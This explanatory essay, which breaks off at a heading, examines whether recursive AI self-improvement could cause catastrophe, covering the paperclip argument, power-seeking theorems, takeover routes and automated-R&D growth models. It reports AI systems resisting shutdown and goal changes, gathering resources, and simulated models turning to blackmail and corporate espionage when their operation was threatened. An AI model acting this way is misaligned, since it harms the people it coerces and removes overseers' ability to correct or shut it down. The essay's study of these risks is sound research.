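# How rapid AI self-improvement could cause large harms without a misspecified goal

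## What is AI self-improvement, and what does the paperclip story say about its danger?

Recursive self-improvement is when AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. If this happens fast enough, it could cause an intelligence explosion, in which years of AI progress take place in months or less. The idea dates from around 1960 and remained speculative for decades. AI companies now delegate a large part of their own research and development (R&D) to AI systems, so what could go wrong has become a practical question.

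The best-known example of how AI self-improvement could cause large harm is the paperclip case, a thought experiment in which one superintelligent system with the wrong goal destroys everything of value to make paperclips. Self-improvement could also cause large harm without a misspecified goal, in ways that differ from the paperclip case at particular steps of its argument.

### What counts as self-improvement

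Ordinary machine-learning systems already improve with experience, so the word "recursive" has to pick out something more. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, separate three layers of a learning system. The policy, *h*, performs the task: it is a model together with its prompts, memory and tools. The inductive bias, *B*, is the set of choices that govern how the policy learns, such as the training objective and the rules for selecting data. The update function, *U*, is the procedure that revises those choices. Each cycle *t* then has two steps:

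hₜ₊₁ = A(hₜ, Eₜ₊₁), where the learning process A runs under the bias Bₜ

(Bₜ₊₁, Uₜ₊₁) = Uₜ(Bₜ, hₜ₊₁, Fₜ₊₁)

Here *E* is new experience and *F* is feedback on performance and on earlier attempts at improvement. The second equation is recursive because *U* appears on both sides. *U*, the procedure for improving the learner, can rewrite itself, and the new version makes later improvements.

The survey's example is a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches. The agent could add an instruction to its own prompt to run tests first, which changes *h*. It could change the rule that picks its training examples, so that later versions learn from more corrected mistakes, which changes *B*. Or it could replace the method by which it revises such rules, and use the new method from then on. Only replacing the method meets the survey's definition. The British statistician I. J. Good made much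 the same distinction in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). He defined learning as modifying a procedure in response to experience to improve it, and "learning of type II" as improving the method used to modify it.

Most writing about the dangers uses the term more loosely, for any case in which AI systems do part of the work of building better AI systems. This includes three quite different situations.

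AI can speed up human researchers by writing code while people choose the questions, design the experiments and judge the results. This is already routine. The policy paper *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

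AI can also plan and carry out the research itself, while people set the aim and look at the outcome. By Anthropic's own count, AI completed 26% of the company's R&D work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March.

Finally, AI systems could build their successors with little human involvement, deciding what to try, running the training and judging whether the result is better. Chan and colleagues treat this as something that has not happened yet but could within a few years.

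Self-improvement can be recursive with or without human involvement. Pu and colleagues note that even their strict definition allows human approval to remain part of the loop. As people withdraw, less of each cycle has to wait for them, and they see less of what it changes.

### Good's argument and its proviso

Good (1962) imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton, educating it, teaching it how it was built and asking it to design a larger and more economical machine. He thought science would then develop explosively. Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave a short version of the argument that later writers keep returning to. It defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine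 could design even better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Burden, 2023, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field).

None of the steps before the proviso makes the machine docile. The explosion, if it happens, follows from capability alone. Good also relied on the machine itself to provide the means of controlling it, which makes little sense if its docility is in doubt. Even so, his abstract opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. A few lines later he predicts that ultraintelligent machines will design all later machines, and he declines to guess what principles they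 will use. If he is right, a docile first machine is not enough, because its successors have to be docile too.

The argument also has a gap in the middle, because each improvement may be harder for a machine to make than the one before. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers tried to close this gap with a "proportionality thesis", under which increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) spell out what this assumes in *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the main philosophical arguments for catastrophic risk. In symbols, the thesis is C(t) = a × I(t), where *I* is the intelligence available at time *t*, *C* is the capacity to design intelligent systems and *a* is a positive constant. The equation makes sense only if we can multiply amounts of intelligence, as we can multiply lengths,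 rather than just rank systems as more or less intelligent.

The review does not dismiss the argument, however. Proportionality only has to hold for enough improvements to carry AI far past human level. The argument also doesn't require a single quantity called intelligence, because any ability that can be used to improve itself would be enough, such as the ability to design and train AI models.

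### The paperclip case

Good did not describe what a machine that was not docile would do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an example in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He first uses paperclips to show that artificial minds need not share human motives. A superintelligence could have the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and would resist any attempt to change that goal. Later in the paper, he attributes such a goal to a well-meaning team of programmers who make a big mistake in designing the goal system. The machine then turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), an encyclopaedia-style entry, explains that the example deliberately uses a dull product because nobody is likely to build such a system, and because paperclips carry none of the emotional associations of curing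 cancer or winning wars.

Bostrom supposes that AI might go from roughly human-level to superintelligent in days rather than years. The first superintelligence, he says, would quite possibly have no rival and could thwart anyone who tried to block its top goal. He also argues that it would keep that goal. An agent judges its options by its current goals, and replacing a goal makes that goal less likely to be achieved, so the agent won't replace it. Bostrom presents this as good news because a machine that starts friendly will stay friendly, but the same reasoning implies that a machine that starts with the goal of making paperclips will keep that goal too.

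Besides telling the paperclip story, the 2003 paper warns that developers might build a superintelligence to serve only themselves or whoever commissioned it. It also warns that a superintelligence might create a false utopia, which seems attractive but has irreversibly lost things essential to human flourishing.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered the obvious fix of asking for a limited number of paperclips. In Burden's retelling, a system is told to make one million paperclips and then shut down safely. It makes the million but can never be quite certain of its count, and each recount slightly raises the probability that it has completed its task. Because its goal gives no weight to anything else, it has a reason to convert the planet into paperclip-counting equipment. Bostrom calls such outcomes perverse instantiation, meaning that the system achieves its task in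 an unexpected and bad way.

### The argument in five premises

Without the paperclips, the argument runs as follows.

1. Through self-improvement, one AI system becomes far more capable than people.
2. The system has a final goal, and that goal stays stable.
3. The goal is wrong, because the system's makers specified it badly or because the system learned a different one in training.
4. Whatever the goal is, the system has reason to gather resources and resist correction.
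5. No one can stop it.

If all five hold, the system takes what people need to live and people cannot prevent it.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent system could still pursue a foolish one. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The thesis is hard to refute under that definition, because being good at achieving goals does not determine which goals a system has. Some philosophers answer that a richer kind of intelligence would include reflecting on one's goals and revising them.

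Bales and colleagues distinguish two ways an AI can end up with a wrong goal without being given a foolish instruction. In reward misspecification, the training signal rewards something the designers did not want. For example, developers rewarded one system for points in a boat-racing game, and it steered in circles collecting points instead of winning the race. In goal misgeneralisation, the signal may be fine, but the system learns a goal that matches it only in the situations it met in training. For example, one system learned to collect shields in a virtual world with monsters, and kept collecting them where there were no monsters and this was wasted effort.

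The premise about resources and correction rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that very different final goals give a capable agent the same intermediate aims. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that goal-seeking systems would develop "drives" towards self-preservation, self-improvement, rational behaviour, resource acquisition and resistance to changes in their goals. Bostrom later generalised the point and named it. Bales and colleagues use the example of a system whose goal is to prove theorems, which would benefit from money because it could hire research assistants or pay for computers to search for proofs. The argument does not assume malice. Caplan (2016), an economist replying to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, reproduces Yudkowsky's formulation that a paperclip maximiser does not hate you but can use your atoms, so leaving you alive would mean giving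 up paperclips. Caplan grants at least that AIs are not "automatically nice".

An off switch would not easily solve these problems. Burden summarises a result by Nate Soares and colleagues that shows why. Suppose the designers assign a value to someone pressing the switch. If the value is too low, the system will resist shutdown, and if it is too high, the system will try to get people to press the switch. If the designers set the value so that the system is indifferent, the system has an incentive to take large risks and force a shutdown in all but the best outcomes.

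The last premise, that no one can stop the system, is easiest to accept if the system is vastly cleverer than everyone else. Bales and colleagues add two reasons that don't require a single, vastly cleverer system. Software is easy to copy, so AI systems might prevail by numbers if they cooperated. People might also hand over power willingly, as a military might hand over control of its drones.

The review finds little consensus on how strong the whole argument is. Some theorists regard extinction as the default outcome. Joseph Carlsmith put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 above 10%, and others doubt that the risk is that high. The review concludes that the central questions remain unsettled, and that debate should shift from goals in general to the goals that real systems are likely to acquire. Refuting any one of the five premises would defeat the paperclip argument, but it would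 not show that self-improving AI is safe, because other routes to disaster don't require all five.

### Which premises the other routes drop

Chan and colleagues name three ways an intelligence explosion could raise the danger: capabilities could grow faster than society can steer or adapt to them, people could lose oversight and control of AI systems, and checks on power could erode. Only the loss of control resembles the paperclip case. The breakdown below divides the proposed routes more finely.

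| Route to harm | What happens | What it drops from the paperclip argument |
|---|---|---|
| Faults passed between generations | AI systems build a flaw into their successors, and it persists or grows | The single stable goal (2); the flaw may not be in a goal at all |
| Defences outrun | New weapons or attack methods arrive before protection against them | The AI's own wrong goal and its resistance to correction (2, 3, 4) |
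| Seizure of power | A few people use AI that obeys them to overpower everyone else | The wrong goal (3); the AI does what its controllers want |
| Races and war | Rivals cut corners or strike first because they fear losing | The runaway system (1 to 5); fear of one may be enough |
| Gradual disempowerment | AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state, and their influence goes with their role | The single dominant system and its wrong goal (1, 3) |
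| Unsteered competition and growth | Firms, states and AI systems compete in ways that harm people, though nobody chose the result | The single system with one goal (1, 2, 3) |

A seizure of power is the harm most like the paperclip story. The system can be as capable and unstoppable as Bostrom's, but its harmful goal comes from the intention of whoever controls it rather than a programmer's mistake. War differs most from the story, because the damage could come before any superintelligence exists. Chan and colleagues note that the mere prospect of a decisive military lead could push rivals towards pre-emptive action.

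### Accident, misuse and structure

The routes also differ in what would have to change to prevent them. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) write that the field had divided AI risks into accidents and misuse. Accidents are harms from systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes. Misuse is harm from people who use AI unethically, for instance to disrupt politics with faked video. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, and so to a single agent. The harm would have been prevented if an engineer had been more careful or a criminal had been stopped.

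Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structural risk, which arises from the incentives and situation a technology creates. Changing one agent's behaviour would do little to reduce this kind of danger. They compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than which event set it off. Their historical example is the outbreak of war in 1914. On one prominent interpretation, which scholars still debate, Europe's interlocking railway schedules forced governments into rapid, all-or-nothing mobilisation, which contributed to a war that grew largely out of defensive decisions. The railways worked as intended and nobody misused them. AI could have a similar effect if it helped states find one another's hidden missiles and submarines. A government that feared losing its ability to retaliate would feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis, and this could lead to war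 even if no AI weapons were involved.

One event can belong to more than one category. After an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, commentators blamed its vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched that brake off because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, and an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors. The crash was an accident, but its causes were largely structural. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later commentary, acknowledges that the categories overlap.

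The labels also imply judgements about blame. In the discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah observed that people call the Boeing 737 MAX disasters accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" sounds as though no particular person or organisation was at fault. This is a reason to use "structural" carefully, because companies that race each other are making choices as well as responding to incentives.

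Under this scheme, the paperclip case is an accident because well-meaning programmers make a mistake. A coup with obedient AI is misuse. Gradual disempowerment and unsteered growth are structural. The case of outrun defences is mixed. An attacker misuses the technology, but the attack succeeds only because defences take longer to build than the weapon.

### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

The paperclip story is usually told as a sudden catastrophe, in which people lose the ability to intervene within a short period, so the precautions have to be right beforehand. In a gradual catastrophe, no single step is decisive. Each transfer of work or authority to AI may be useful and, on its own, reversible, but together the transfers leave people unable to change course. People have more time to respond, but events are less likely to alarm them.

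The pace of AI progress does not determine whether its harms are sudden or gradual. An intelligence explosion could have slow effects. Chan and colleagues point out that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. They also expect that automating state functions will weaken checks on power over the longer run, because rulers will need fewer people's cooperation. Slow progress could still end in a sudden attack if one government decided that a rival was about to pull ahead.

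## What do critics say the paperclip story gets wrong?

Critics make four main complaints about the paperclip story. They say that developers train modern AI systems rather than writing goals into them, and that a capable system need not pursue a goal coherently or seek power to reach it. They also say that the story has only one agent and that it draws attention away from the people and companies that build AI. Some of these complaints apply only to the example, while others also challenge the five-premise argument behind it.

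### Nobody writes the goal

In Bostrom's 2003 version, the programmers make a mistake when they design the machine's goal system. Developers of today's language models instead train a network to predict very large amounts of text, then adjust it by rewarding the answers they prefer. The finished system has no line of code specifying its goal that a programmer could get wrong.

Yudkowsky has complained that people misread the paperclip story. According to a historical note in the forum LessWrong's entry on the thought experiment, many readers thought it was about outer alignment, where people fail to give a system the right goal. Yudkowsky says he meant inner alignment, where people aim for one goal but the system's internal processes settle on another that looks completely arbitrary to them. The Alignment Forum's version of the entry now has a title that reflects this, *Squiggle Maximizer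 (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*. It describes a hypothetical AI that fills the universe with tiny molecular squiggles shaped like paperclips, which nobody would have asked for.

The clarification fits Yudkowsky's use of the story better than Bostrom's, but it is still a good reply. The argument never depended on a written instruction, and developers who cannot write a goal into a system have less control over the goal it ends up with.

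The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks this reply underrates what training does. He accepts that trained systems pick up unintended goals. One agent learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. But that agent was very simple, whereas a language model trained on text from nearly every area of human knowledge can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake.

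Thorstad also tested a scenario by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours to run more trials. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was no longer among the best, to imagine being that machine. It listed sensible research strategies, and when he suggested giving people tumours, it refused on moral grounds.

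A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it would do. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (Sornette, Lera and Wu, 2026) discusses experiments in which Anthropic researchers placed leading language models in simulated scenarios with conflicting goals or a threat to the model's continued operation. Many of the models resorted to blackmail or corporate espionage, and some did so after acknowledging the ethical rules against it. The scenarios were artificial, and some researchers warn against reading too much into them, but they do show that a model can understand a rule and still break it.

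Sornette and colleagues attribute blackmail by language models to the text the models learn from, rather than to a strange goal. That text records laws, contracts, negotiations and conflicts, so it contains coercion as well as cooperation. They describe it using the anthropologist Alan Fiske's four kinds of human relationship: sharing within a group, ranking by authority, taking turns on equal terms, and trading at a price. Blackmail combines ranking and trading, because the blackmailer dictates terms as a superior does and names a price as a seller does. Training with human feedback makes the cooperative patterns more prominent but leaves the coercive ones in place, and these can take over when a model holds sensitive information and faces a threat.

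The blackmail results fit this explanation, but they also fit the paperclip argument. The models had assigned goals and risked losing the chance to pursue them, which is when instrumental convergence predicts resistance. The two explanations imply different remedies. If the strategy comes from the human record, the system is just as dangerous, and correcting its goal will not remove the strategy. Sornette and colleagues expect prohibitions to hold in some situations and fail in others.

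### From a wrong goal to a takeover

Even if a trained system ends up with a wrong goal, the paperclip argument relies on instrumental convergence to explain how that goal would lead to a takeover. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, distinguishes three versions of this idea. The weakest is that power would help an agent achieve most goals. A stronger version is that many agents will therefore pursue power. The paperclip argument needs the strongest version, in which many agents pursue power so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control of its future.

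Thorstad illustrates the gaps with the example of robbing a bank. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Few people would accept an offer of world domination. To show that AI systems would behave differently, we need to know what else they care about and how much.

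Several researchers have tried to close the gap with mathematics. In 2015 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares modelled a universe of separate regions, in which one agent moves resources around to maximise its total utility. If the agent doesn't care what happens in a region, it strips that region whenever this brings a net gain elsewhere. Caring may not be enough to prevent this. Let *c* be the most utility the agent could lose through changes in the region. The agent will still take resources from it if

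U(taking the resources) > U(leaving them) + c

Thorstad finds this true and unsurprising, and compares it to how he grinds up coffee beans every morning, whose welfare he cares little about. The outcome depends on how much weight the agent gives to the region where people live, and that weight is an input to the model. Designers who set it high would get an agent that moves resources towards people.

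Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more sophisticated result in 2021. They define the power of a situation *s* as the agent's average ability to do well from there, across the rewards it might turn out to have:

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the value of the best plan available from *s*, R(s) is the reward for being in *s* now, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. The expectation E averages over possible reward functions. Turner and colleagues shuffle a set of rewards among the situations an agent can reach. Shutdown is a single situation that leads to no others, so most shuffles put the highest reward elsewhere. If an agent can end up in three situations by staying on and in one by shutting down, staying on is the better choice in three-quarters of the shuffles.

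Thorstad's counterexample replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. The agent can move between these states but can never leave the network. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If the agent would go there, designers have an easy way to make it harmless. But a sophisticated agent might see that all the sheep-counting states are much alike and value Dreamland no more than shutdown. In that case, the number of states an option leads to isn't a good guide to what such an agent would do.

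He makes a similar point about morality. Someone who meets an old lady can help her, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the moral values of these acts count against helping, but this doesn't make a moderately decent person likely to mug her.

These objections show that the theorems fall short, but they don't show that AI systems won't seek power. *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, written while its author was still looking for a general theorem, concedes that one of the author's earlier power-seeking results was "a bit tautological" but still finds the informal reasoning strong. Thorstad claims only that the argument needs other support.

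The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, goes further and tests the idea that a superintelligence with an unknown goal would probably seek power. He imagines an agent called Sia. A function *D* gives every possible world *W* a number for how well it satisfies Sia's desires. Because we know nothing about those desires, Gallow draws the numbers at random. Every world has the same expected value, values above and below it are equally likely, and learning the value of one world reveals nothing about the others. Sia then chooses the act *A* with the highest expected utility, where P_A(W) is the probability of each world if it does *A*:

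EU(A) = Σ P_A(W) × D(W)

For any two acts, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other, so it is as likely to prefer leaving resources alone as gathering them.

Small biases appear when there are three or more options. An act with several possible outcomes gets an average of their values, which tends to fall near the middle. If the values follow a normal distribution, the spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to √Σ P_A(W)². This is 1 for an act with a single certain outcome and about 0.71 for an act with two equally likely outcomes. Acts with a wider spread are more often the best or worst option. Sia therefore favours acts that leave less to chance, though the bias can be slight. In Gallow's illustration, three acts have probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29%. He sees no reason to think that gathering resources generally leaves less to chance. Self-improvement may leave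 more to chance, because Sia can't be sure what a cleverer version of itself will choose.

Gallow finds two other biases. Sia will often prefer to keep its current desires, as Bostrom predicted, and it favours choices that lead to further choices. The second bias can lead Sia to risk its survival, even though it sounds like a drive to survive. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends a game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. With random desires it will tend to play, because playing opens up more choices. Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked for a number up to a billion may be more likely to pick 500,000,000 than a less round number, but they are still unlikely to pick it.

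Gallow's results depend on how he samples desires. Bales and colleagues object that he samples from all possible desires, whereas human intentions, training methods and technical limits shape the goals of real systems. His results also depend heavily on the assumption that the value a system places on each world is drawn independently. A system that wants more of something, such as paperclips or proofs, values worlds according to how much of it they contain, and resources usually help it get more. Random, independent draws almost never produce a desire like that. Gallow has a strong case against the claim that a superintelligence with any goal would be dangerous by default, but systems with open-ended goals may still be dangerous.

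Other philosophers dispute parts of instrumental convergence that matter for self-improvement. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, we cannot assume that a rational system will keep a wrong goal while it rewrites itself. Bales and colleagues also describe an argument by Peter Salib that an AI might avoid improving itself because it could not be sure of controlling the improved version's goals. This argument applies to a system that decides for itself whether to improve, and is less reassuring if a company decides.

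### Do capable systems fail coherently?

Thorstad and Gallow both grant, for the sake of argument, that an AI has goals and acts on them. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether models fail in the consistent way that a wrong goal would suggest. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. They split a model's error into two parts:

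Error = Bias² + Variance

Suppose a model answers the same multiple-choice question 30 times. If it picks the same wrong answer every time, the error is all bias. If its answers scatter, much of the error is variance. The researchers call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". A score of 0 means the model always errs in the same way, and a score of 1 means its errors have no consistent direction. A system that competently pursued a wrong goal would show bias, while high variance looks more like a series of industrial accidents.

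Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open models, usually taking at least 30 samples per question. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs that automatic tests could check, and questions about AI safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. In every setting, errors became less coherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. To check whether this was only because harder questions need more reasoning, they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were still much less coherent, though about equally accurate.

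Model size had a mixed effect on coherence. In the Qwen3 family, which goes up to 32 billion parameters, larger models' errors were more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the researchers call this trend noisy. They also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

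The measure is easy to misread because it is a ratio. Suppose a larger model cuts its total error from 40 to 10 while variance's share rises from 50% to 80%. Its errors are less coherent, but the model is more reliable because its variance has fallen from 20 to 8 and its squared bias from 20 to 2.

The tasks also limit what can be concluded about the paperclip case. Most had a known right answer, and Hägele and colleagues believe that the models' training did not reward anything seriously different from what the tasks required. They worry that where training does reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias would come to dominate as models improve, because more capable models would get better at doing what training rewarded. They therefore conclude that research on misspecified goals becomes more important. The models they tested date from 2025, and developers have since released much stronger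 ones.

Incoherence can also be reduced. When the researchers averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each science question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. They point out that averaging won't work where actions are irreversible. But much AI research is software work, and an AI system that writes training code can try many versions and keep the best.

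Developers also have commercial reasons to want more coherent systems. Bales and colleagues cite Joseph Carlsmith's argument that systems with goals are useful for complex tasks, so developers may build them deliberately, or training may produce them unintentionally. However, Eric Drexler, who has written on advanced AI since the 1980s, argued in 2019 that developers can and should build advanced AI without such goals. The Hot Mess results weaken the assumption that a failing system is pursuing a stable wrong goal, but they don't rule out such a system.

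### One agent or many

The paperclip story sets one machine against everyone else, and the formal models similarly focus on one agent. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, a single decision-maker allocates every resource, and Turner's agent explores an environment with no rival planning against it.

AI systems will share the world with firms, governments and other AI systems, and the danger may come from how they interact. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, has described how competing automated firms could harm people without any one system taking over. Sornette and colleagues likewise see amplification as the main risk. Human societies have lived with contradictory values and poor government partly because people and institutions act slowly, which leaves time to correct mistakes. AI that speeds everything up would remove that time.

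Defenders can answer that the argument doesn't depend on there being only one system. Bostrom's story has only one because he imagined a very rapid rise. If progress is slower, several systems of similar strength may exist, and each could still have a wrong goal and a reason to gather resources. The systems may also be less independent than they seem, because a company can run thousands of copies of the same model, all with the same flaws.

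Rivals make the conclusion less certain, though, because they can restrain one another. Gallow adds that other thinking agents tend to create more decisions, so a system that favours having choices might have a reason to keep people around. This criticism challenges the premise that nobody can stop the system. It also points to harms that can occur even when every system does what its owner wants, which the paperclip argument does not cover.

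### Corporations as paperclip maximisers

Two science-fiction writers have argued that something like the paperclip maximiser already exists. In the essay *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), Ted Chiang discusses a variant in which an AI designed to pick strawberries destroys civilisation to grow more of them. He compares it to a technology company that pursues growth and market share whatever the damage. He says the machine lacks insight, meaning the ability to step back and ask whether its goal is worth pursuing, and he thinks markets discourage executives from using theirs. In the talk *Dude, You Broke the Future!* (2017), Charles Stross describes corporations as old, slow forms of AI. He says they follow their own rules to pursue profit, can outlive everyone who works for them, and may capture the regulators who are supposed to control them.

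Both writers also object to where people direct their concern. Chiang finds it ironic that people want to make future AI friendly when society has failed to give corporations a sense of ethics.

Much of this comparison supports the paperclip argument. Companies that sell entirely different products all seek money, market share and favourable laws, as instrumental convergence predicts. Sornette and colleagues suggest that language models could also learn how to behave like ruthless companies, because their training text includes records of coercive labour practices and monopolies' take-it-or-leave-it contracts.

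The comparison does not hold because corporations remain under some human control. A corporation acts through people, who can refuse an order, leak a document or resign. Customers can stop buying from it, and governments can fine it or break it up. These checks often fail, but they limit how far a company can go. The paperclip argument is about a system that has escaped such limits, so we cannot use the record of corporations to judge how likely such an escape is.

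Critics who say the paperclip story misdirects attention could be right even if its argument is sound. Their complaint matters in practice because someone who thinks of AI risk as a mistake inside a machine will look for a technical fix, and may overlook the executives who decide what to train, how quickly and with what precautions.

### Would almost any learned goal be enough?

Yudkowsky and Soares gave the best-known recent defence of the underlying argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They agree that developers grow AI systems through training rather than designing them piece by piece, and think this makes the danger worse. They compare this training to evolution, which favoured people who sought out energy-rich food. People came to like sweetness, and later invented sweeteners with almost no energy. In the same way, an AI could end up with goals that matched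 its training but that nobody intended. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could better achieve almost any such set of goals by using the world's resources for something other than keeping people alive.

*Paperclip maximizer* has examples of the same idea. An AI whose goal was to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, might turn all available matter into computers. One whose goal was to create more smiles might fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces.

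The complaint that nobody writes a goal into modern systems refutes only the paperclip example, and the comparison with corporations does not refute the underlying argument either. Thorstad's objection is harder to answer, because it concerns how far a learned goal has to go wrong to cause a catastrophe. Thorstad points out that a system which cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned but harmless. Catastrophe requires something much worse, such as a system that gives far too little weight to human disempowerment, or one that values some other goal so highly that achieving more of it outweighs any concern for people.

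Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce one of these results almost every time. Their comparison with evolution supports part of this claim by showing that selection can produce wants that later no longer match what was selected for. It doesn't show that the mismatch will nearly always be catastrophic. Evolution also left most people caring about their children, their friends and to some extent strangers, and those attachments have survived large changes in how people live. The blackmail experiments are more direct evidence, because they show models pursuing an assigned goal at a person's expense, but the harm in them is far less severe than the argument requires.

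## How fast could self-improvement go, and how fast is it going now?

The paperclip argument assumes that self-improvement makes one AI system far more capable than people. Most other routes to harm require less, but they also become more dangerous if AI improves faster than people can respond. A growth model from economics suggests that AI progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. That estimate depends on a few uncertain numbers and leaves out some obvious obstacles. The acceleration measured so far is much smaller. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, largely because of AI.

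### How the loop works

Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which AI systems that get better at research act like additional researchers, and this larger workforce then builds better AI systems. The paper concentrates on software (algorithms, data and code) because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost immediately, while better chips usually take years because of manufacturing and construction.

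Chan and colleagues estimate that a company's automated workforce could equal 2 million to 200 million researchers, whereas leading AI companies employ thousands. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which is roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, and the range allows for a tenfold error in either direction. The estimate assumes that an AI system as good as an expert would need about as much computing power as today's systems.

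Twenty million automated researchers would not necessarily make progress thousands of times faster than a few thousand people, because many of them might try the same ideas. Chan and colleagues argue that the effect could still be large, since progress would probably slow dramatically if AI companies had a tenth as many researchers. This is a reasonable argument that research labour matters today, but it is weaker evidence of how much the ten-millionth researcher would add.

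Earlier technologies had feedback loops too. Engineers use computers to design better chips for better computers, and this has not caused an explosion. Chan and colleagues think AI may differ because it could take over a growing share of the research itself, so that each improvement speeds up more of the process that produces the next one.

### A simple growth model

The supplement to the paper makes the loop precise. Let *A* be the quality of AI software and *E* the effective amount of research labour. Software then improves at the rate

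dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ sets how much faster progress gets when more researchers work on it. The exponent β sets how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

growth rate = E^λ / A^β

With a fixed number of human researchers, *A* rises, *E* does not, and growth slows. Full automation changes this because better software also means more research labour. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers. Chan and colleagues therefore set *E* = *kA*, where *k* is a constant, and the growth rate becomes

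growth rate = c × A^(λ−β), where c = k^λ

The returns to research effort, *r*, is the ratio λ/β. As software improves, growth speeds up if *r* is above 1, stays steady if *r* equals 1, and slows down if *r* is below 1.

Chan and colleagues take their values from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), in which Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated *r* from the history of three subfields of AI research. The central estimates of *r* range from 1.2 to 1.9. Averaged across the subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01.

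With these values, a doubling of software quality has two effects. New ideas become harder to find, which cuts the growth rate to about half. The workforce also doubles, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^1.40, or about 2.64. The net effect is that growth becomes about 1.31 times as fast, so the next doubling takes only 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is the paper's estimate of the recent pace, the second takes about 3.4 months and the third about 2.6. Growth becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine and add up the times:

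4.5 months × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, AI would make a year's worth of progress at today's pace in about five weeks.

The result is sensitive to *r*. The table below shows the same model's results for other values of *r*, with β fixed at 1 and a first doubling time of 4.5 months.

| Value of r | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
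|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 123% | Never, because progress keeps slowing |
| 1.0 | 100% | Never, because the growth rate stays the same |
| 1.2 | 87% | About 31 months |
| 1.4 | 76% | About 17 months |
| 1.9 | 54% | About 9 months |

All of these times start at full automation, which no company has reached. They also depend on *r* staying constant. Chan and colleagues accept that *r* must eventually fall below 1, because computation has physical limits, but nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

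### How good are the estimates of r?

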